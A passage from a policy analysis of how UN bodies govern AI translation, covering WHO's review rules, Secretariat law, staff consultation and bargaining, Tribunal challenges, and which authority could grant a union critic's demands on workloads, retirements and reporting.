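An organisation can turn general guidance into rules that limit how staff use AI, as WHO has done. *External facing*, an entry in WHO's guidance on AI, bars staff from using AI translation for governing-body documents, official communications or publications unless the translation team reviews and approves the result. For meetings with outsiders, a second entry, *External facing* (2026), allows only AI interpreting tools that WHO's language group has tested and approved, on the grounds that nobody can review simultaneous output before people hear it.

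These rules let language staff veto a text or a tool, which goes further than advice to keep a human in the loop. They protect WHO's documents and reputation but not its translators' jobs, so a team with the final say on every page could still have too few people to read them all.

AI agents, which carry out several steps on their own, will need rules too. ITU is piloting one that edits and formats documents after translation. In October 2025 the UN system's heads of IT recommended a common strategy for agents, with a draft due by mid-2026. They suggested language services as one of the first trials. According to UN CEB, Henrietta Ridley of UNICEF proposed at the same meeting limits on what agents may do and thresholds for bringing in a person. In translation, this could mean that a person sees only the pages the software flags as doubtful. That would be a big change from having a translator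 read every page, although officials could describe both as having a human in the loop.

### What binds the Secretariat

The UN Charter is at the top of the Secretariat's internal law, followed by the General Assembly's resolutions, then by the Staff Regulations, which the Assembly adopts, and the more detailed Staff Rules, which the Secretary-General issues. The Secretary-General also issues bulletins, and senior managers issue administrative instructions. In *Villamoran* (2011), the UN Dispute Tribunal placed guidelines, manuals and memoranda at the bottom and held that they lack the legal authority of properly issued rules.

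The language-services framework is guidance, while the 20% increase in workload standards comes from an Assembly resolution. A reviser who cites the framework against the standard will therefore lose. The Secretary-General could make parts of the framework binding by putting them into a bulletin or an administrative instruction, as long as they did not contradict the Assembly.

The Staff Regulations and Rules limit how the UN may dismiss people. When it abolishes a post, it must try to find the person another suitable one, giving some kinds of appointment preference over others. These protections begin when someone stands to lose a job, so they don't apply when a translator retires and nobody recruits a successor. The colleagues who take over the work have no legal claim to the empty post. This gap is the best legal support for Abdellaoui's argument that AI can displace jobs without dismissals.

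### How staff are represented

Staff at each main duty station elect a union or staff council. The Staff Regulations require the Secretary-General to keep in contact with staff to ensure their "effective participation" in resolving questions of staff welfare, including working conditions. The elected bodies can make proposals. The Staff Rules also require management to send them drafts of general instructions on these subjects for comment before the instructions take effect, unless an emergency makes that impractical.

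Local joint committees deal with matters at one duty station. The Staff-Management Committee, which has equal numbers of staff and management representatives, deals with matters that affect the whole Secretariat. If a Geneva translator complained about a standard that applies in all four conference centres, the Geneva union would normally take the complaint to this committee. The committee advises the Secretary-General, who makes the decision.

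Suppose DGACM wants its Arabic translators to produce seven pages a day and their representatives think six is the most they can do well. Under consultation, DGACM has to explain its plan and consider the objections in good faith, but it can then impose seven. Under collective bargaining, DGACM could not make the change until both sides agreed or a procedure they had accepted, such as arbitration, settled the matter. The agreement would also bind management the following year.

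The UN's unions have long wanted more than consultation. In 2013 they accused Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon of taking away their right to negotiate in the Staff-Management Committee. Staff also have some informal power. In March 2018, UN staff in Geneva stopped work over a pay cut and disrupted a session of the Human Rights Council.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency that promotes collective bargaining around the world, already bargains with its own staff. It signed a recognition agreement with its staff union in 2000, and the two sides have since made collective agreements on matters such as harassment and grievances. Governments still decide the ILO's budget, so an international organisation can bargain with its staff without taking that power from governments. However, bargaining covers only what the ILO's head has the power to give, and the same would be true in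 the Secretariat.

A union represents the people who elect it, so it might bargain for lighter workloads at the expense of freelancers or of delegates waiting for documents. Slow negotiations could also delay a tool that most translators want.

### Going to the Tribunal

Because the UN is immune from lawsuits, its staff must challenge its decisions through an internal system. A staff member normally has 60 days to ask management to review a decision. Management should answer within 30 days in New York or 45 elsewhere, and the staff member then has 90 days to apply to the Dispute Tribunal. Either side can appeal the judgment to the UN Appeals Tribunal.

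The Dispute Tribunal hears claims that a decision broke the terms of a person's appointment. A union cannot bring its own case against a policy, although it can ask to submit a brief in someone else's case. A translator could challenge a poor appraisal based on the new standard, but nobody could ask the Tribunal to order DGACM to negotiate or to hire more revisers.

The 2023 workload case shows how little consultation requires. The Tribunal rejected the case and accepted as sufficient the meetings that managers had held after the Assembly chose the number.

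Staff are even less likely to win a challenge when the Assembly leaves management no choice. In *Lloret Alcañiz* (2018), a case about a new salary scale, the Appeals Tribunal sided with the Secretary-General because he was carrying out an Assembly decision. A challenge to the 20% increase itself would probably fail for the same reason. A translator would have a better chance challenging a decision DGACM made itself, such as how it credits a particular kind of work.

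### Who could grant the demands?

| Abdellaoui's demand | Who could grant it |
|---|---|
| Independent impact assessments before large-scale rollout | Secretary-General or General Assembly |
| Binding negotiation on staffing and working conditions | Secretary-General for matters under his control, Assembly for a general right |
| No automatic job substitution, including not replacing retirees | Secretary-General, within the approved posts and available cash |
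| Independently verified standards for each language | DGACM for the measurements, Assembly for the numbers |
| Right to reject unreliable output | DGACM |
| Investment in recruitment, training and passing on expertise | DGACM, with the Assembly for extra money |
| Reporting to member states on real costs and benefits | Secretary-General, or the Assembly by asking for it |

Impact assessments are most useful before a tool arrives, because afterwards nobody can measure how the work went without it. The International Monetary Fund already has a list of more than 160 possible AI uses, and different departments review the risks of proposals, according to UN CEB. This review is internal and covers risks, whereas Abdellaoui wants an independent study of jobs, health, environment and human rights, but it shows that an organisation can examine many uses systematically.

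Managers would probably object to the delay. DGACM and the UN's IT office built the core of a chatbot for searching official documents in about two months, not counting testing and certification. An outside study of its effect on human rights could easily take longer. A sensible rule would require a full assessment only for tools that change staffing or how much staff must produce, and a short form for the rest. The Secretary-General could order this, and the Assembly could ask the UN's Joint Inspection Unit or its external auditors to do the work.

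Abdellaoui's environmental point belongs in such an assessment. Her growth figures, from the International Energy Agency, cover data centres worldwide, so they don't show how much electricity UN translation uses, which may be very little. Her complaint that the UN has not said whether it measures this is fair, since the 2022 principles call for continuous assessment of AI's environmental impact. ITU already has some of the data. Its translation tool handled about 1.7 million webpage requests in the year to November 2025, and the agency tracks the cost. To estimate the footprint, it would also need the energy used per request, which its cloud supplier would have to provide. Remote or AI interpreting might save some travel, so the net environmental effect could be positive or negative.

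The standard objection to binding negotiation is that member states decide budgets, which is largely true. The figures for posts and other spending in a United Nations budget proposal for DGACM go to the Assembly through the ACABQ, the Assembly's budget advisory committee. The Assembly also approves the calendar of meetings, as a United Nations draft resolution for 2026 shows. The Secretary-General therefore can't sign an agreement that promises the Arabic service a fixed number of translators.

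But he writes the budget proposal that governments start from, and he can consult staff while writing it. His managers also choose the software, assign the documents, and decide which vacancies to fill first and how much credit a post-edited page earns. None of this requires a General Assembly vote. If DGACM's head called consultation unnecessary in 2021, as staff reported, that overstated the point about member states. A voluntary agreement on software, deadlines and credit for different tasks would not require the Assembly to amend the Staff Regulations, although a general right to bargain probably would.

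**Retirements.** Abdellaoui objects to "automatic" substitution, so she need not be asking the UN to replace every retiree. Replacing every one would freeze today's staffing even if demand shifted from one language to another. Managers would also answer that they can't recruit without cash, which was true for the 2024 vacancies.

Requiring managers to record why a language post has stayed empty for more than, say, six months would address most of the concern. If the reason was software, the record would include an estimate of the hours saved and who had checked it. The Secretary-General could introduce this rule by administrative instruction at almost no cost. The records would also provide evidence, now missing, of whether AI is behind any particular vacancy.

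**Standards for each language.** The main argument for separate standards is that experiments have found different time savings in different languages. Managers can reply that a single standard is simpler and that the Assembly chose it. DGACM also has less freedom here than in 2021, because the Assembly told the Secretariat in December 2022 to apply the individual standards in full. A lower standard for Arabic would therefore probably need the Assembly's approval.

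DGACM could still change how it counts the work, as it planned to do when it discounted recycled text. In 2025 the UN system's network of language-service managers discussed how to assess and credit new kinds of work, according to ITU. An extra allowance for pages where the machine draft was poor would help the languages with weaker tools without requiring governments to vote for unequal standards. Outside auditors could check the timings, which would answer Abdellaoui's call for independent verification.

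**Rejecting machine output.** Translators can already discard a machine draft, but they get no extra credit for the time it takes to start again. The UN's policy against retaliation probably wouldn't help a translator who was penalised for discarding one, because it protects people who report misconduct or cooperate with an audit or investigation. A translator can contest a poor appraisal before a panel of colleagues, but only after the rating is on record.

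Translators might reject usable drafts to get a lighter target. A reviser could check a small sample of rejected drafts, and unusually high rejection rates would be noticed quickly, though the cause might be a bad translation engine rather than a lazy translator. DGACM could try this in one service next month.

Hardly anyone opposes recruitment and training in principle. FICSA called retraining a priority in 2024, and UN managers routinely promise it. The disagreement is over money and time. UN CEB reports that O2 would deliver its first results with existing resources, so people are presumably writing guidance and testing tools on top of their other work. DGACM has already cut back training once to save cash.

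To recruit more staff, the UN needs the Assembly to provide money and governments to pay their dues. Passing on expertise costs less. If DGACM gave revisers credit for the hours spent explaining corrections to junior colleagues, revisers would not have to choose between teaching and meeting their own targets.

**Reporting to member states.** Member states ordered the 20% increase, so they have an interest in knowing what effect it had. The Secretariat already publishes output, vacancies and delegates' ratings every year, but those reports do not show how much time staff spend correcting machine drafts or what the software costs in each language.

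ITU gives its member states some of this information in its annual report on languages, which covers spending, pages translated into each official language and use of its machine translation tool. The report gives no figures for errors or staff hours, so members can't tell whether cheaper translations were also worse. DGACM could add all of these figures to its yearly report on conferences without waiting for instructions. Any government can also ask for them, broken down by language, in the next budget debate.
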